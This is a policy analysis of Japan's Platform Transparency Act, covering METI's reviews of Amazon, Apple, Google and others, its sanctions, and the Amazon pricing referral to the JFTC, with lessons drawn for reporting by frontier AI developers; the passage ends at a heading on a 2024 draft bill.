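METI concludes that the burden is not excessive. It supports this well for disclosure and complaint handling, because most of the companies operate worldwide and already have to do similar things elsewhere, such as in the European Union. For the yearly report, it argues only that it administers the law in a way that respects the companies' autonomy, which is not evidence of how many hours the work takes.

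Complying with the Act takes real work. Amazon employs staff, including in-house lawyers, to deal with it, and its legal, public affairs, help desk and enforcement departments all contributed to the report for fiscal 2024. After filing the report, the company had to answer two rounds of questions from METI. The METI team that administers the Act has seven posts, not counting managers and staff who work one day a week, and METI puts the pay for those posts at about 35 million yen a year. If ITIF's figure is roughly right, one platform spends at least four times that amount on the Act.

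## How METI reviews the reports and what has changed

METI reads the companies' reports over the summer with help from outside experts and publishes its evaluation the following winter. The 2026 review covers conduct between April 2025 and March 2026. The Cabinet Secretariat's slides and METI's call for public comments give the schedule for that review.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | The expert panel discusses which topics to concentrate on |
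| May | The companies submit their reports |
| 29 June | The panel discusses what to ask the companies |
| 17 and 18 August | The panel discusses the answers and follow-up questions, on malls the first day and on advertising the second |
| October | The panel drafts and agrees its opinion |
| 20 November | METI publishes a draft evaluation and invites comments until 20 December |
| Mid-January 2027 | METI plans to publish the final evaluation |

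If a mall unfairly closed a seller's account in April 2025, METI will publish its final evaluation of that year about 21 months later. For a closure in March 2026, the wait is nine or ten months. Earlier reviews took about as long, judging by the publication dates METI lists.

| Fiscal year under review | Final evaluation | Full months since the start of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22 December 2022 | 20 |
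| 2022 | 2 February 2024 | 22 |
| 2023 | 14 February 2025 | 22 |
| 2024 | 17 December 2025 | 20 |
| 2025 | Mid-January 2027 (planned) | 21 |

METI hurried in 2025 to finish before app stores moved under the smartphone law on 18 December, according to MLex. This saved about two months. Faster review can't save much more, because 12 of the 21 months are the reporting year and companies take another two to write their reports. Reporting every six months would cut the longest wait by half a year even if METI worked no faster, but would double the number of reports.

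### What METI learns from other sources

The new reports had little influence on the choice of topics for 2026. The panel discussed the topics on 22 May, when some companies were probably still writing their reports (Amazon had filed on 30 May the year before). The slides give a reason for each of the 14 topics, and none came from anything a company had just reported. Seven came from complaints or interviews with users, including several complaints that Rakuten overcharged sellers for extras such as warehousing and advertising. Four followed up the previous year's findings. METI chose two because advertisements that impersonate other people had become a public problem, and one because foreign companies often have trouble with the job of manager in Japan.

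Many of the complaints reach METI through its Digital Platform Consultation Desk, which trade associations run. METI's *Evaluation on Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (2022) names the Japan Direct Marketing Association for online malls and the Mobile Content Forum for app stores. Their staff know the business, and sellers can approach them without going to the platform first.

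The desk can help in individual cases much faster than the yearly evaluation can. The direct marketing association raises problems with Amazon, and Amazon told METI that when the desk brings a case Amazon seems to have mishandled, the company quickly lifts the suspension or repays the seller.

METI also learns from the desk where complaints are concentrated. The desk received 221 enquiries about suspended Meta advertising accounts in April, according to 日本時事新聞, and Meta's explanations for suspensions became one of the topics for 2026. The users who contact the desk aren't a representative sample, and METI warns that some of them have misunderstood the platform's terms. A large number of enquiries is a good reason for METI to investigate, but METI can't use it to estimate what share of suspensions were wrong.

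METI relies on surveys for that, covering mall sellers, advertisers and the publishers that carry advertisements. In the survey of mall sellers presented to the panel in June 2025, 27 percent of respondents had sent Amazon a complaint or enquiry. Of these, 57 percent thought the response was adequate, though nearly half of that group thought it was slow. Another 40 percent thought it was inadequate.

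Amazon itself reports a more favourable result, with 88 percent of help desk complaints resolved to the seller's satisfaction, though the survey also covers ordinary enquiries and other departments.

The survey also asked sellers about Amazon's explanations. Among sellers who had queried a change in Amazon's terms, 44 percent received an explanation they understood, 50 percent received one that left some points unclear and 6 percent received none. Among sellers who had questioned or contested a return or refund, 46 percent accepted Amazon's explanation, 42 percent did not and 11 percent never got one. Amazon could truthfully report that it explains nearly all of these decisions, and METI would still not know that about half the sellers were dissatisfied with the explanation.

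METI cautions that sellers answer these surveys based on their own experience and understanding of the rules, which may differ from the platform's, and that they don't always provide the details METI would need to check their claims.

### The expert panel and its questions

The panel is officially called the Monitoring Meeting on the Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms. According to Shibata and Wakui, it had ten members in the first review, half of them specialists in competition law and policy, and sent each platform about 100 questions. The 2026 panel has 11 members. Five consider both malls and advertising, and the others consider only one of the two. At least five of the 11 are practising lawyers or teach in law schools. The chair, Seijo University professor Okada Yosuke, has led the panel since the first review.

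Trade and consumer associations attend as observers. According to the minutes in METI's *デジタルプラットフォームの透明性・公正性に関するモニタリング会合 2023年度 第11回 議事録* (2023), officials from other agencies, including the JFTC, do too. The JFTC, which may later have to decide on a referral, therefore hears much of the discussion beforehand.

Until 2025 the panel questioned company representatives at hearings. That year METI switched to written questions, in two rounds, on about three topics per company. It reasoned that the topics involved complicated internal systems and that written answers would let companies separate confidential details more carefully. Its exchange with Amazon, published as *Amazonへの質問、Amazonからの回答及び事務局によるAmazonへの更問*, contains 12 questions and 17 follow-ups. METI removed the complaint figures and the headings of two follow-up questions from the public version.

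In its previous evaluation, METI asked whether Amazon's manager in Japan had the power to investigate and correct problems. Amazon answered that the manager is a director in its legal department, has a supporting staff that includes lawyers, and can take a disagreement to senior people in the business. The manager can't see all internal information, particularly on action against fraud, and has to ask the department that holds it. Amazon said no department had ever refused such a request. METI also asked how the manager's time is divided among various duties, but its summary of the answer lists the duties without percentages.

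METI judged these arrangements adequate. Its questions had given it much clearer information than Amazon's yearly report, but that information still came from Amazon, and METI does not mention checking it against actual cases the manager had handled. METI kept the matter open because of evidence from sellers. It cited the survey and complaints to the desk about stock replies and enquiries passed between departments, and asked Amazon to improve further and give a more concrete account in its next report.

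### What METI found in its evaluations

In its first evaluation, in December 2022, METI concluded that the platforms had generally become better at disclosing their terms. It found that they had described many of the measures they had chosen for themselves, but that how these worked and whether they had any effect was "not clear in many cases". METI asked the companies for figures, examples and evidence from internal audits, and wanted them to say what was still going wrong.

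The best-known result of that review comes from a survey of sellers and app developers, in which about 70 to 80 percent said the platforms' disclosures and advice services had become clearer and more courteous. Between 80 and 90 percent also said platforms had given them at least a month's notice of changes in terms.

METI presented the survey to the panel on 14 March 2022, less than a year after designating the platforms and before they had filed any yearly reports. The answers may reflect the new disclosure duties or the companies' preparations for the first review, but they can't reflect an evaluation that METI published nine months later. The survey also relied on people's memories of earlier conditions. Most importantly, a platform can explain a high fee clearly and politely without lowering it.

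One documented change concerns online crane games, a Japanese amusement in which players operate a real claw machine from their phones. Google had been tightening its rules on gambling apps, which threatened these games. After consulting the Japanese companies that offer them, Google set up a trial system of certification and monitoring so that the games could stay in its app store.

Google also rewrote its notices to developers. It told METI that clearer warnings had led to 70 percent fewer objections from developers who didn't understand why it had suspended them. Changing its notices about accounts linked to an offender's account led to 18 percent fewer objections from developers who misunderstood the reason. METI wanted figures like these, but they come from Google, and developers may also stop objecting because they have given up.

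Yahoo Japan disclosed that it might favour its own group's shops when displaying products. It then wrote a policy on such conflicts of interest and made the practice subject to internal audit. METI praised this highly, which gave other platforms some reason to be equally frank.

METI was also suspicious in that first year because Apple had received only three complaints through the form it created for the Act. METI suggested that developers might not know the form existed. Three years later, it pursued Rakuten and LY Corporation over similarly low counts.

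METI's February 2024 evaluation added digital advertising and contained more detailed accounts from the companies. In August 2023, for instance, Amazon had published a single page listing its most important rules. Some sellers said changes in terms had become easier to notice because alerts now appeared on the screen where they managed their shops. Others said they still got too little notice, or that they received frequent announcements with little information about the effects.

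METI also found that one platform had changed its terms several times in one year without giving reasons. Article 5 normally requires reasons for such changes, so the platform may have breached a binding duty. METI didn't name the company in that passage, so the company avoided the bad publicity that is supposed to put pressure on companies under the Act.

The third evaluation, in February 2025, was much more demanding. METI asked Amazon, among other things, to explain who may edit a product page and how a seller can get an error on it corrected. In the fourth, in December 2025, METI concentrated on the selected topics and followed up the rest more briefly. The panel's draft of that evaluation acknowledged some progress but expressed continuing concern about the weak bargaining power of smaller Japanese businesses (MLex, *Japan's METI panel weighs draft evaluation of tech companies under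 platform-to-business law*, 2025), the problem that had led to the Act.

### Why two sceptics changed their minds

Shibata and Wakui published the most careful outside assessment in February 2023, two months after the first evaluation. They had expected the Act to fail, partly because platforms are secretive, METI has few staff and sellers fear retaliation. They also thought that the penalties were too small to matter, and that transparency might leave the terms as unfair as before, since a platform whose sellers can't leave could publish a harsh rule in plain Japanese. The Act doesn't define fairness, so they feared that METI would settle for fair procedures rather than fair terms.

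By early 2023 Shibata and Wakui thought METI had achieved a good deal, and they reported that most competition law scholars who had followed the Act agreed. Platforms seemed to suspend accounts less readily and to handle complaints about suspensions faster. Shibata and Wakui saw this as better treatment of sellers, not only better communication, because a suspension can cost a seller its income.

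They offer several explanations for the platforms' cooperation. A good reputation helps a platform attract sellers, which is especially important for Rakuten and Yahoo Japan because they compete with Amazon. These two companies also deal with the government constantly and may want to stay on good terms with it. Amazon, Apple and Google needed the government's goodwill less, but they had seen the European Union pass the Digital Markets Act, which imposes strict rules on the largest platforms. If the Japanese Act failed, Japan might adopt similar rules, and the Cabinet Office was already working on regulation of Apple's and Google's mobile businesses.

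Competition law may have worried the companies too. The JFTC had asked a court for an emergency order against Rakuten in a dispute over free shipping. In a private lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court held the restaurant site Tabelog liable for damages after it changed its ranking method without notice and a restaurant lost business. Shibata and Wakui suggest that the foreign companies may not have realised how gently the JFTC usually enforces the law.

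They also credit METI's staff. The team had an approachable leader and several young lawyers on temporary appointments who would otherwise have worked at established law firms. Its officials understood the platforms' business and knew the leading scholars. Five of the panel's members also regularly advised the Cabinet Office and the JFTC, so a company that made a bad impression on them risked trouble with those bodies too. The platforms gave METI a lot of information even when it didn't use its legal powers, perhaps to prevent unfavourable and possibly mistaken comments in the published evaluation.

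These explanations are plausible, but Shibata and Wakui offer them as possibilities and don't test them against one another. Their assessment also may not be entirely independent. The minutes of panel meetings in November 2023 and October 2025, which give only surnames, list a member named Wakui. If this is the same person, one of the two authors later helped conduct the reviews.

Several of the reasons are also temporary or specific to the period. Lawyers on temporary appointments leave, and the threat of a stricter law works best before one is passed, as Japan has now done for app stores. A government that copied the Act would get the yearly report and the evaluation, but it would need its own capable staff and a credible threat of stricter law.

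Cooperation also had limits. Shibata and Wakui list three things that had not moved by 2023:

- Apple and Google had made no substantial change to their payment systems for apps. METI reported that Google was extending a trial of other payment methods to Japan, for apps other than games, but it doubted that more payment options alone would create competition over fees of 15 to 30 percent.
- No platform had introduced a system to compensate sellers or developers for wrongful suspensions. METI had asked platforms to consider it, pointing out that when software suspends accounts automatically, a certain share of the decisions will be wrong.
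- Nobody outside the companies could verify what they said about their data and algorithms. A panel member had pointed out that explanations alone were not enough, however detailed.

Shibata and Wakui propose that competent, independent auditors check how each platform uses data and algorithms, and that METI hire its own experts to assess the auditors' reports. They doubt that companies would accept this without the threat of severe penalties. Almost everything in a frontier developer's report would raise the same difficulty, because it would concern how software behaves, which the regulator can't check by reading the report.

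They add that METI hears only from those already in the market, namely platforms and their sellers. A company that wants to start a rival mall has no obvious place in the process, so the reviews are unlikely to do much for competition between platforms.

### Which improvements the Act can take credit for

Some changes almost certainly happened because of the Act. On 1 April 2021, the day METI designated Rakuten, the company published a page collecting the information the Act requires. Apple created its complaint form for the Act. METI asked Amazon for a full account of returns and refunds, and Amazon supplied one. Each change closely matches the duty or the request, and it is hard to think of another reason for it.

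The crane game system is a slightly weaker case. Foreign regulators are unlikely to have caused it, because it concerned a Japanese product and followed talks with a Japanese group. But Google might have held those talks anyway to keep popular games in its store.

It is harder to credit METI with changes that a company would have made worldwide. In April 2023 Google began to publish the full text of new app store policies in advance, instead of only a summary. Meta launched a live chat service for people with account problems in 2022, the year METI designated it, but METI didn't review the company until 2023. METI notes that some measures in its 2024 evaluation had begun before its 2022 evaluation, and it underlined the measures that companies were reporting for the first time. Shibata and Wakui accept that the timing in Japan may have been a coincidence, and that the platforms may have been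 adapting to foreign laws or changing their business for their own reasons.

The panel's survey result does not include a comparison with similar platforms outside the Act, which would help show whether the Act caused the improvement. Qoo10 was one such platform until June 2026. If METI had asked sellers on Qoo10 the same questions in 2022, and 40 percent had reported an improvement there against 75 percent on the designated malls, that would have been strong evidence that the Act caused the difference. If the figures had been about equal, the cause would more likely have been something that affected the whole industry.

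The app stores also allow a comparison between two laws. From 2022 onwards, METI asked Apple and Google to explain their fees and discuss them with developers. The smartphone law took full effect in December 2025, and both companies published new terms, according to *Apple、Googleの新規約（スマホ法施行後）の利用状況アンケートの集計結果のご報告* (2026) from the Japan Online Game Association (JOGA), one of eight trade groups that surveyed app businesses about the terms. The new terms don't necessarily mean lower fees, but the timing suggests that a binding law led the companies to act on an issue where years of published requests had achieved little.

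Cost would explain this pattern. A clearer notice or a better complaints form costs a platform little and may save it some enquiries. Compensation for wrongful suspensions or a new payment system could cost it a large share of its income, and avoiding embarrassment in a yearly evaluation is a weak reason to accept that loss.

### Too strong or too weak?

The Japan Association of New Economy objects to de facto duties and unverified facts in the evaluations. In its comment on the draft of the February 2025 evaluation, it argued that a company can't fix a problem if METI has its facts wrong. It also asked METI never to treat an earlier evaluation as grounds for a recommendation, and accused it of changing the meaning of the law. METI had written that yearly reports should include complaints from shoppers, while the association believed that Parliament had meant only complaints from sellers.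 METI made this point only in the evaluation of malls, so the advertising platforms had no proper chance to object.

The association has a good case on the last point, because a ministry shouldn't settle the meaning of a general rule in an assessment of three companies. But its demand for verified facts goes too far, since unverified accounts from sellers helped METI discover the undercounting at Rakuten and LY Corporation. A better rule would let METI ask questions based on suspicion but require it to verify the facts before it criticises a company in public.

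METI adopted one of the association's suggestions, though the comment may not have been the reason. The association had complained that companies couldn't tell what METI "requests" from what it "expects", and in December 2025 METI defined the terms. It "requests" action where the law or guidelines contain a specific duty, and "expects" action where it relies only on the general duty to improve. It also says it will "watch" how a company responds to an earlier criticism.

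ITIF makes a related complaint on behalf of American companies, arguing that the public evaluations let Japanese businesses pressure a platform that has broken no law. This is true, and the designers largely intended it.

Other critics call the law "toothless". Sakamaki and Kwaak (2025), in *Japan's digital-transparency law to remain key for fair platform practices*, asked Suguru Iwaya, the director of METI's digital market policy office, about this criticism. He replied that the law would continue to play an important role, and that METI was considering wider coverage and updated rules. This doesn't really answer the criticism, since a law that covers more companies can still be unable to make any of them do something expensive. METI addressed the criticism more directly that December, when it said it would consider recommendations and other measures if companies failed to improve.

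### From procedures to outcomes

In 2026 METI began shifting from checking whether companies follow the required procedures to demanding measurable outcomes for business users, according to *Can Japan's co-regulatory model deliver better business dealings with Big Tech?* (Sakamaki, 2026). Panel members discussing Meta and TikTok increasingly wanted to know whether the companies' efforts were making any difference to businesses.

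METI had already asked for quantitative results in 2022. Experience since then has shown that a company can easily satisfy a request for better procedures. Amazon can give its manager in Japan a higher rank, set up a specialist team and hold more training, all of which look good in a report, while 40 percent of the sellers who contact it still consider its response inadequate.

Outcome measures would have to be hard for companies to redefine. For suspensions, METI could ask how many accounts a platform suspended, how many of those decisions it reversed and how long the sellers waited, then compare the answers with its own survey. A company could still improve its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals, so METI would need all three numbers and the sellers' opinion of them.

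This approach suits malls because they make thousands of such decisions every year, each affecting a seller. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risks from AI has no comparable yearly count. A developer with poor safeguards and one with excellent safeguards may both report zero catastrophes, so the regulator has to judge them by test results, near misses and the quality of their procedures.

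## Recommendations, fines and referral to the competition authority

A company that ignores METI's yearly evaluation breaks no specific rule, because the Platform Transparency Act only requires it to try to improve. To press the company further, METI has to use the Act's sanctions or ask the JFTC to take the case.

### From recommendation to fine

When a company breaches a disclosure duty in Article 5, METI first recommends a remedy, such as publishing its ranking factors, and must announce the recommendation publicly. If the company fails to comply without good reason, METI may order it to, and must announce that as well. A company that defies the order risks a fine of up to 1 million yen, or about 7,000 dollars. There is no fine for the original breach, so a company could hide its ranking factors for three years and avoid a fine by publishing them when METI recommends it.

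The text published by Japanese Law Translation provides weaker sanctions for the company's other duties.

| What the company did | METI's response | If the company ignores METI | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached a disclosure duty (Article 5) | Published recommendation | Published order | 1 million yen for defying the order |
| Took inadequate measures of its own (Article 7) | Published recommendation, if "particularly necessary" | No order possible | None |
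| Punished a user for complaining to METI (Article 10) | Published recommendation | No order possible | None |
| Filed no yearly report, or a false or incomplete one (Article 9) | | | 500,000 yen |
| Gave no answer or a false one to a formal demand, or obstructed an inspection (Article 12) | | | 500,000 yen |

There is a case for stopping at recommendations under Article 7. The Act lets each company choose its own measures, so a fine would punish a company for missing an unwritten standard. But this leaves METI with only a weak sanction for conduct that matters a great deal to sellers, such as how carefully a platform reads an appeal.

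It is harder to see why METI can't order a platform to stop retaliating against sellers. The ban on retaliation is as definite as any disclosure duty, and METI relies on sellers to tell it what the reports leave out. If an online mall closes the account of a seller who went to METI, METI must recommend that the mall stop retaliating but can't force the mall to comply.

METI can avoid part of the problem by issuing a ministerial ordinance that expands what platforms must disclose. In the review of the Act that listed its measures against Amazon Japan, METI said it would consider changing its ordinances and guidelines where platforms had failed to improve and sellers suffered badly as a result. For instance, it could require platforms to disclose a deadline for answering appeals, and then order a platform that withheld its deadline to publish it, but it still couldn't order the platform to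 answer appeals well.

Sakamaki and Kwaak put to METI the criticism that the Act is "toothless", which is fair as far as the fines go. A mall just large enough for designation sells a million yen of goods in less than two minutes. The fines are criminal penalties, which only a court can impose, and they apply to the employee responsible as well as the company. A conviction might therefore worry managers more than the amount, but METI would first have to persuade prosecutors to bring a case about a web page or a form.

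Proving that a yearly report is false would also be difficult, partly because METI's power to inspect is limited. Article 12 allows METI to demand information from a platform and its sellers, enter the platform's offices and examine its books. METI may use these powers only for decisions about designation, or as far as it needs to for a recommendation or order. The article doesn't mention the yearly report or referral to the JFTC, so METI can't send inspectors just to check whether a report is true or to build a case for the JFTC.

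This limit matters less when METI already suspects a problem, because most subjects in a report also fall under Article 5 or Article 7, and METI can inspect to decide whether to make a recommendation. It matters more for routine checks. Auditors pick files at random because they don't know where the errors are, but METI must have a possible breach in mind before it can ask to see files.

### The recommendations to Amazon and Apple

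METI issued its first recommendations on 2 August 2024, according to Arab News' *Japan issues 1st advisories under platform law to Amazon, Apple* (2024). By then the Act had been in force for three and a half years.

The recommendation to Amazon concerned the fee that a seller pays on each sale. The fee is a percentage of the price, and the percentage depends on the product's fee category. In May 2024 it was 8 percent for televisions, 10 percent for toys and 15 percent for home and kitchen goods. Amazon decided the fee category itself, but sellers chose a product type and a place in the mall's tree of categories when they listed a product, and could reasonably assume that these choices determined the fee. If a seller listed a 10,000-yen product as a toy and Amazon treated it as a kitchen item, the fee would be 1,500 yen instead of the 1,000 yen the seller expected.

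In its reasons for the recommendation to Amazon Japan, METI found three breaches of Article 5:

- Amazon's contract and help pages did not make clear that Amazon chose the fee category, or how it chose.
- Amazon moved some products into a more expensive category without telling the sellers, after charging them the lower fee at least once.
- Amazon changed the list of categories itself between March 2023 and May 2024 without announcing the changes in advance. It dropped "home appliances" at 15 percent, for instance, and added "household and kitchen appliances" at 10 percent.

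The second finding depended on how METI interpreted the Act, which normally requires at least 15 days' notice of a change in terms. Amazon's published terms had not changed when it moved a single product to another category, but METI reasoned that once Amazon had charged a seller a certain rate for a product, that rate was one of the terms of its dealings with that seller. Sellers could look up the current category by opening the inventory screen, searching for the product, clicking on the estimated fee and then clicking on an icon beside it. METI decided that this did not count as notice and that Amazon had to send an email or something similar.

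METI had evidence of these practices because several sellers had taken their cases to its consultation desk. On 25 April 2024 it used Article 12 to demand the full history of the fee categories. Less than three weeks later, Amazon published new guidelines with examples of the products in each category. METI found the guidelines inadequate because they gave no criteria, so a seller whose product wasn't among the examples had no basis for objecting.

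Amazon's formal answer to the demand was also incomplete. Amazon gave the categories as they stood on 7 May and from 14 May, but did not supply the earlier changes until later. METI called this deeply regrettable but mentioned no penalty in its published reasons. The Act may not provide for one, because it punishes omissions from a yearly report, but only a missing or false answer to a demand under Article 12.

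In its yearly report that spring, Amazon presented the matter as an improvement. It wrote that it had reviewed its procedures to make sure sellers received proper notice when a fee category changed, but did not disclose that it had raised sellers' fees without notice.

METI recommended that Amazon state clearly that it decides each product's category and how it does so. It also recommended that Amazon notify sellers of any change, give the reasons and provide a way to object. The head of the company had to acknowledge the violations, and Amazon had to inform its staff and sellers, and report to METI every three months for a year. METI did not ask Amazon to refund the higher fees or stop deciding the category. Amazon was planning a new system that would give sellers 90 days' notice before reclassifying a product.

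Amazon added an explanation of its categories to the guidelines on 10 September 2024, the day before METI's expert panel questioned it. METI was still dissatisfied in its February 2025 evaluation. It quoted the sentence in Amazon Japan's contract that defines the fee and concluded that the sentence was not clear or plain Japanese. Sellers had also complained that they couldn't tell whether Amazon applied the percentage to the price with or without tax. METI couldn't tell from the page either, and asked Amazon to specify which it was.

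Digital Policy Alert's *Published METI recommendations to Amazon, Apple and iTunes* records that from March 2021 to December 2023 Apple and its subsidiary iTunes did not consistently provide Japanese translations of their terms or say when these would be ready. From January 2024 Apple promised translations within a month, but delivered some late. METI recommended that Apple set up an internal system for compliance, inform its employees and report back, in Japanese, within three months. The Act stopped covering app stores about 16 months after the recommendation.

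Both cases show the kind of breach METI can handle with its own sanctions. METI could prove the breaches largely by comparing documents with the Act, and the companies could fix them by publishing information or sending a notice.

### When METI must refer a case

Article 13 covers conduct that both impedes transparency and fairness and breaks the ban on unfair trade practices. METI must refer such conduct to the competition authority if it affected more than one seller, caused substantial harm or was otherwise serious.

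Referral is therefore optional only in small, isolated cases. If a mall unlawfully withheld 50,000 yen from one potter, METI could choose whether to involve the JFTC, but it would have to if the mall did the same to two. Since platforms deal with sellers mainly through standard terms and software, almost any practice important enough to refer will have affected many sellers.

In practice, METI has more freedom than this suggests. The duty begins only once METI has found a violation, and the Act sets no deadline for finding one and doesn't require METI to look. METI could spend years asking a platform about a doubtful practice without ever deciding that it was unlawful. The JFTC can open an investigation at any time without a request from METI.

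### The Amazon pricing case

On 25 November 2024, METI made a request under Article 13 about what it called unjust restrictions by Amazon Japan on how sellers set their prices.

Sellers on Amazon often offer the same product and share one product page. Amazon chooses one offer as the featured offer and displays it prominently with the purchase buttons. From September 2019, an offer could be featured only if its price was no higher than the lowest price for the same product on other shopping sites. Amazon Japan called that lowest price the "competitive price". If no seller met it, the page showed no featured offer.

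Suppose the lowest price for a kettle on Rakuten is 5,000 yen, and three sellers on Amazon offer it for 5,200, 5,400 and 5,600 yen. None of these offers qualifies to be featured. The cheapest seller can cut its price by 200 yen or accept that few shoppers will find its offer. Most purchases on Amazon are of featured offers, according to Jiji Press, so sellers had little choice but to cut their prices, and some sold at a loss. A seller that didn't offer the kettle on Rakuten had no control over the price it had to match.

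Shoppers may have paid less as a result, at least for a while, but the JFTC was concerned about competition between malls. If Amazon takes a fee of 15 percent and a rival mall takes 5 percent, a seller could charge 10,000 yen on Amazon and 9,000 yen on the rival mall and keep about 8,500 yen either way. The lower price would attract shoppers to the rival. Under Amazon's condition, the seller would lose its featured place on Amazon if it charged 9,000 yen on the rival mall. It would then have a strong reason to raise its price there, and the rival would gain little from its lower fee.

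The JFTC had dealt with a similar practice before. In 2016 it inspected Amazon over a contract clause that required sellers to give Amazon prices and a product range at least as good as those on rival sites. It closed the case in 2017 after Amazon deleted the clause, according to The Japan News' *Japan Fair Trade Commission Probes Amazon Japan* (2024). Amazon introduced the pricing condition about two years later, and its software penalised sellers who didn't match rival prices, even though the contract no longer required them to.

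The JFTC inspected Amazon's offices on 26 November 2024, the day after METI's request. It also suspected Amazon of pressing sellers to pay for its warehousing and delivery service. On 27 November it announced the investigation and asked current and former sellers for information, according to Digital Policy Alert. *JFTC sets up website to gather tips on Amazon Japan's suspected antitrust* (Yajima, 2024) reported that the JFTC hoped to speed up the case by gathering information from many sellers. The JFTC could enter Amazon's offices and demand reports from its American parent, but like METI it needed sellers to describe what had happened to them.

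On 11 November 2026 the JFTC closed the case through the commitment procedure, under which a company carries out a binding improvement plan and the JFTC makes no finding of violation. Amazon has six months to change its product pages, and the JFTC will monitor the plan for five years, Jiji Press reported. Amazon will clearly display the cheapest offer on its site even if the product costs less elsewhere. In the kettle example, shoppers will easily find the 5,200-yen offer.

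| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Start of the pricing condition (September 2019) to METI's request | About 5 years and 2 months |
| METI's request to the JFTC's inspection | 1 day |
| Inspection to approval of the plan | 715 days, or just under 2 years |
| Approval to the deadline for changing the pages (May 2027) | 6 months |
| Start of the pricing condition to that deadline | About 7 years and 8 months |

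METI had been responsible for Amazon for more than three and a half years when it made the request. The JFTC was fairly quick by comparison. The JFTC expects the plan to bring improvements sooner than the similar cases that authorities in the United States, Germany and Canada have been pursuing.

The plan has drawbacks for sellers. Without a finding of violation, a seller suing for damages has no ruling to cite. Press reports of the plan also mention neither repayment to sellers who sold at a loss nor the warehousing and delivery service.

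### What the referral added

The JFTC can't have prepared an inspection of one of the country's largest retailers overnight. It must have been planning one before METI's formal request arrived, so in practice the request did not start the investigation. METI and the JFTC had probably agreed on the timing. METI may also have made the request partly because Article 13 required it to, once it had concluded that Amazon was breaking the law and that many sellers were affected.

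METI may still have helped the JFTC earlier by passing on what it had learned from sellers. The two authorities were certainly in contact. METI's *デジタルプラットフォームの透明性・公正性に関するモニタリング会合 2024年度 第７回 議事録* (2024) lists a JFTC official at the panel's hearing of Amazon on 11 September 2024, eleven weeks before the inspection. The same official had attended the hearing a year earlier, according to METI's *デジタルプラットフォームの透明性・公正性に関するモニタリング会合 2023年度 第６回 議事録* (2023). But the official headed an office that studies digital markets and does not investigate companies, and attending a public-policy hearing is very different from receiving evidence for a case. The JFTC also knew Amazon well from its own investigations and could have heard about the pricing condition directly from sellers.

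At most, the evidence suggests that METI's work may have made the investigation easier. It doesn't show that the JFTC would have missed the conduct, or acted later, without the Platform Transparency Act.

One argument for separating review from enforcement is that a company will speak more frankly to a ministry that can't punish it, and such close contact can weaken that advantage. Amazon's representatives at the hearing were lawyers who could see from the list of participants that the competition authority was listening, so they had good reason to be careful about what they said on pricing.

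### Whether the yearly reports had shown the conduct

The Act requires platforms to disclose any demand that sellers match their prices elsewhere, and METI asked Amazon whether it made such demands in practice. Amazon Japan denied it in answers dated 23 October 2024, 33 days before the referral. It wrote that sellers were free to set their prices, and that it sometimes told them what price would improve their chances of being featured but never asked them to cut prices by comparison with other shops or websites.

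This is hard to reconcile with what the JFTC described two years later. A seller that would lose most of its sales by refusing a condition for a prominent place on the page is unlikely to see much difference between that condition and a request. Amazon might argue that they differ because the seller can refuse and still list the product.

Amazon also told METI that it had trained its staff not to interfere with sellers' prices. It had audited its compliance every year from 2018 to 2020 and found no demands for matching prices. The pricing condition began in the middle of that period. The audits may have looked for contract clauses and for employees pressuring sellers, and so missed a rule built into the software.

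In February 2024, METI sent a survey to 48,000 businesses that sold or had probably sold on the malls, and analysed 1,288 responses. Just under 20 percent reported that a platform had asked them to match prices or terms elsewhere. The figure covers all three malls, so it doesn't show how many of these sellers were referring to Amazon.

METI published its evaluation on 14 February 2025, less than three months after the referral. It nevertheless concluded that all three malls, including Amazon Japan, were meeting their disclosure duty on price matching. It reasoned that, given the companies' explanations of their training and internal rules, it could not say that the disclosures differed from actual practice. On this subject, the evaluation quotes only Amazon's answers to METI's questions, not its yearly report.

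METI didn't explain how this was consistent with its request to the JFTC. It may have wanted to avoid commenting on an open investigation, or thought that the duty to disclose a demand was separate from whether the pricing condition was unfair. Either way, anyone who relied on the evaluation would have thought there was no problem. METI did ask all three companies to support such statements with facts and evidence in their next reports.

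Sellers knew about the pricing condition because they had to know what price to match, so METI and the JFTC could learn about it despite Amazon's denial. If Amazon had used a rule that sellers couldn't see, such as a hidden penalty in the search rankings, the report and the answers would have given METI no reason to suspect it.

### What a useful referral requires

Referral was worthwhile in the Amazon case because a separate law already banned the suspected conduct, the enforcer had the skills and powers to investigate it, and addressing the harm could wait or the harm could be at least partly undone.

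METI could use Article 13 only because the Antimonopoly Act bans unfair trade practices. It can't refer a platform for handling complaints slowly or charging high but lawful fees, however strongly it objects in its evaluation. Similarly, if no law required adequate safeguards, a ministry might read in an AI developer's report that the developer had released a model after weak testing, and have no agency to refer the case to.

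The JFTC already knew the company and the issue, as the 2024 inspection was its third of Amazon since 2016 and it had examined price matching in the first. It could also compel evidence when a company denied a problem, which METI could not easily do with questions and surveys. Even so, the case took almost two years. An enforcer for frontier AI would need the legal power to obtain models and their training records, and staff who could test the models and understand the records. If it began hiring those staff only when the first referral arrived, the case would take much longer.

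The delay was tolerable because the sellers lost mostly money, which can be repaid later. In an earlier case, the JFTC investigated Amazon in 2018 for making suppliers bear part of the cost of its discounts. Under a commitment plan approved in 2020, Amazon agreed to return about 2 billion yen to some 1,400 suppliers, an average of about 1.4 million yen each, again with no ruling on whether it had broken the law (The Japan Times, 2020). The suppliers waited two years or more for the money.

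Repayment would be harder in the pricing case, because nobody knows what each seller would have charged without the condition, and a seller that went out of business in the meantime wouldn't recover. Repayment couldn't undo some of the harm from frontier AI. An improvement plan can't retrieve stolen model weights or bring back people killed in an attack planned with a model's help.

For harm of that kind, an enforcer needs to be able to stop the conduct before deciding whether it is unlawful. The JFTC used a power like this when it asked a court for an emergency order against Rakuten over free shipping. But it could do so only because it already knew what Rakuten was planning.

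## Japan's proposals for reporting by AI developers

On 16 February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor presented the outline of a frontier AI law, the Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI, to a project team of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's ruling party. It was a private proposal by members of the team's working group. It would have applied much of the platform law's method to AI developers, but it never became a government bill.

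### The 2024 draft bill

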